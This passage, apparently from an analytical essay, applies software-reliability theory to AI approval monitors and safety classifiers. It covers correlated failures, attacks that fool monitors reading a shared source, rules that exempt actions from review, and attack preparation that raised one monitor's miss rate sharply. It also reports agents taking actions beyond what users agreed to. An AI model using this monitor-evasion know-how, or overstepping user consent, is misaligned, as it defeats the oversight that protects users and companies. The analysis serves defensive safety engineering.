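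Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, which Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, sets out step by step. They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might have written. The difficulty of an input, θ(x), is the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

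(average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance cannot be negative, so on average such a pair fails together at least as often as it would if the failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Teams that work completely separately can still write programs that fail together, because they are solving the same problem. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

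Littlewood and Miller introduced the general formula with a covariance in 1989. They allowed the two teams to use different methods, so that each has its own pattern of difficulty. Reactor designers go further and give the two halves of a protection system different measurements, such as temperature and pressure. According to modelling work cited in Zhao's thesis, even these systems should tend to fail together, because an emergency that is hard to recognise from one measurement may also be hard to recognise from the other.

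AI-written programs behave similarly. Shape of Code reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with 69 programs written by coding agents from five vendors, a third of them in each of three programming languages. They counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
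| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI programs failed less often than the students' programs, but in two of the three languages the number of joint failures was about 70 times the prediction, compared with ten times in 1986. The prediction multiplies two failure rates, so it shrinks very quickly as those rates fall, but lower rates don't remove the hard inputs that the programs share. The nearly identical counts in the three languages suggest that many of those inputs were the same across languages.

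A second program can still be useful. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that even in Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three versions improved reliability considerably on average. But an average over many possible pairs doesn't give the failure rate of the particular pair a company has.

### Monitors that read the same evidence

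*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested whether a company can avoid shared blind spots by buying its monitors from different developers. An agent proposed to pay an invoice, and twelve monitors voted on the payment. Four small models from different families (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) each served as three monitors, one reading the invoice email, one the company's record of the supplier, and one the supplier's web portal. Each source alone was enough to judge the payment correctly.

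Zanolini attacked the monitors in dozens of ways and measured how strongly their errors were correlated in each of the 66 pairs. The next table shows how well three facts about a pair predicted that correlation. A value of 1 means the fact ranked the pairs perfectly, and 0 means it was no help.

| Predictor of failing together under attack | Pilot | Repeat on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the same source | 0.746 | 0.698 |
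| Same model family | −0.099 | 0.010 |
| Failing together on ordinary payments | 0.135 | −0.113 |

Part of the first row follows from the design, since an attack on one source can reach only the monitors that read it. Two results did not follow from the design. All four families fell for some attacks on their own source, and attacks through the text that all the monitors read did not fool whole families into approving fraud. In the pilot, those shared-text attacks led to a wrongly approved fraud in only 1 of 4,320 verdicts.

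As the last row shows, a company that measures how its monitors' errors overlap on ordinary cases learns almost nothing about which of them will fail together under attack.

Stronger models did not add diversity either. In a follow-up that Zanolini had not preregistered, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on all 1,020 checks. Each was wrong only when its own source contained false details. They resisted every other attack, which made them much better monitors than the small models, but on this task a second model from another company, reading the same document, would have caught nothing more.

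Zanolini therefore recommends counting sources instead of votes, so that the system makes a payment only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources between them. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes, and both let through about 0.1% of frauds. However, one attack made so many monitors refuse correct payments that those still approving them had all read the same source, the invoice. No voting rule for the twelve monitors could be both safe and useful against every attack in the study, so the main hypothesis failed. Adding a thirteenth monitor, a fixed program that compares the payment with the supplier record, solved the problem for these attacks.

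Payments suit this approach because companies keep several records of what they owe. Many of a coding agent's actions have no comparable records. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", that request may be the only evidence of what the user meant, so every monitor has to rely on it.

### Testing for independence

A company would not reduce the testing it needs by checking whether its two monitors fail independently and multiplying their miss rates if they do. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) explains why, using an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two of them fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing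 none. An engineer who took that result as evidence of independence would claim a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

The joint failure rate appears directly in the formula and is not multiplied by another small number, so to show that the system rarely fails, the tester must show that joint failures are at least as rare. This takes as many tests as testing the whole system as a black box. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence at extremely low failure rates but can never confirm it.

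The same argument applies to AI monitors, with smaller numbers. Suppose A and B each miss 1 in 100 demands, and a tester runs both on the same 1,000 demands. Each misses about ten. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 90% chance that the test finds no shared misses. If the joint rate is actually ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 37%. So a test with no shared misses is weak evidence that the joint rate is 1 in 10,000.

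The tester might give B only the demands that A has missed. If B catches 299 of these in a row, its miss rate on them is below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, and the joint rate is below about 1 in 10,000. But A misses only 1 demand in 100, so collecting 299 misses takes about 29,900 demands. Testing a single monitor to support the same claim takes 29,956. With this shortcut B has far fewer demands to check, which could matter if B is a person, but someone still has to prepare just as many dangerous actions.

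A second monitor can still be worth having, because two monitors that each miss several cases in a hundred may together pass a test that neither would pass alone, but the company has to test the combination.

### A partner that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found one arrangement in which multiplying probabilities is valid. It pairs a complex component, which will certainly fail sometimes, with one so simple that it may never fail. At Sizewell B, the hard-wired backup to the computerised protection system was a candidate for the simple component.

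Let p be the complex component's probability of failure on demand, and q the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If the simple component is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex one does. The pair's probability of failure is then at most

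p × q

No covariance is needed, because whether the simple component is perfect does not change from one command to the next. When a monitor misses a command, that command was probably hard, so another monitor is more likely to miss it too. But how hard a command is does not affect whether a ten-line rule contains a mistake.

An assessor who estimates p and q may still worry about an error that affects both, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to prevent. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that both components fail for a common reason:

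probability of failure ≤ C + p × q

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, and consider values of q from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for software that engineers have analysed thoroughly. With p at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.00001, or 1 in 50,000. A monitor that misses 10% of dangerous actions would have the same bound if its partner's q were 1 in 10,000. With this value of C, the bound cannot fall below 1 in 100,000 for any pair, because C is added to the product of p and q.

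The product averages two possibilities, only one of which a company will experience, so it is not a long-run frequency. In the example with the 10% monitor, there is a 99.99% chance that the rule stops everything it covers and a 0.01% chance that it is flawed, in which case the example fleet could have as many as 365 harms a year.

Assessors also have to state how confident they are about p and q. Littlewood and Povyakalo later showed how to combine these levels of confidence, a result that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that q is too, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million times. This holds whether or not the two doubts are related.

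A language model can't serve as the simple component. Testers have already seen language-model monitors miss dangerous actions, and a single failure disproves perfection. Fixed rules, permissions and sandboxes are better candidates because engineers can inspect them.

### What a fixed rule can stop

A monitor that applies its rule perfectly can still fail if the rule checks the wrong condition. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

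Fixed rules for an AI agent work best when the danger depends on what an action accesses or changes, but they can do little when someone's intent determines whether the action is dangerous.

| Danger | A rule that could stop it | What the rule leaves to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data outside the company | Block every network address that is not on a short list | Leaks through an address on the list |
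| Destroying colleagues' work on a shared server | Make the server refuse to delete or overwrite shared branches | Branches that the agent needs permission to delete |
| Damaging a production database | Give the agent no password for it | Tasks that need the password |
| Switching off logs or restrictions | Keep them outside the sandbox | Tasks that must change them |
| Going beyond what the user agreed to | None, short of banning the action altogether | All such cases |

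The last row is the most serious gap, because most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to. If rules stopped 90% of dangerous actions with certainty and the monitor missed 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate would still be 1 in 100. To reach 1 in 10,000 with the same monitor, the rules would have to stop all but 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions.

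Rules also restrict useful work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A list of forbidden commands is less restrictive but much harder to make perfect, because the same command can be written in many ways. Turning on auto mode suspends any of the user's personal rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code, but Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete. A rule that forbids everything except a short list of actions is far easier to check.

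The rule must also be able to block an action by itself. Many of auto mode's fixed rules instead exempt actions from review, and about 36% of the dangerous actions in Ji and colleagues' test bypassed the classifier this way. Littlewood and Rushby's product doesn't apply to this arrangement, because a mistake in the rule lets the action through however good the monitor is.

### Bounding a whole run

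An agent's run may pass through many imperfect components, such as a detector of personal data, a tool that removes it and a classifier that checks outgoing messages. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the whole run breaks a security policy, without assuming that the components fail independently.

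An engineer first tests each component on labelled cases and calculates an upper confidence bound on its failure rate. The policy is a set of logical rules, for example that no message to an outsider may depend on a confidential file. As the agent works, the system records how information moves from one step to the next. Before each new action, it calculates the highest probability of a violation across all the ways the components' failures could be related, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit.

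The exact search grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a faster approximation. They prove that the approximation's answer is never lower than the true worst case, but it may be higher, which can lead to some harmless actions being blocked.

In one example, an agent wants to send out text based on two messages. A classifier gives a 45% chance that one is confidential and a 25% chance that the other is. A monitor that checks each message against a 50% limit would allow both. If the two events are independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential is 59%. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 70%.

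The same caution limits what the method can show about very low failure rates. If harm requires two monitors to miss the same action, and each misses 1 in 100, the worst case is that they always miss together. The bound is then 1 in 100, the same as for one monitor. The engineer can specify that the misses are independent or negatively correlated, but then has to justify that assumption. If instead a failure at any of 100 steps would cause harm, the bound for the run is the sum of the failure rates for each step, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 per step gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 requires a rate of 1 in a million per step, and showing that takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

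The bound also assumes that nothing an attacker does affects when a tool fails, although Solko-Breslin and colleagues let the attacker know the tools, the policy and the failure rates. They suggest the assumption could be justified if the tool receives input only from trusted sources, or if its makers trained it to withstand the changes an attacker could make. They treat checking this assumption as outside the scope of their work.

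The assumption may be reasonable for an agent that makes honest mistakes with trusted files, but it is hard to defend for a language model monitor that reads text an attacker can influence. When Griffin and colleagues changed only how they prepared their attacks, one monitor's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 23%. A bound calculated from the lower figure could be more than a hundred times too low.
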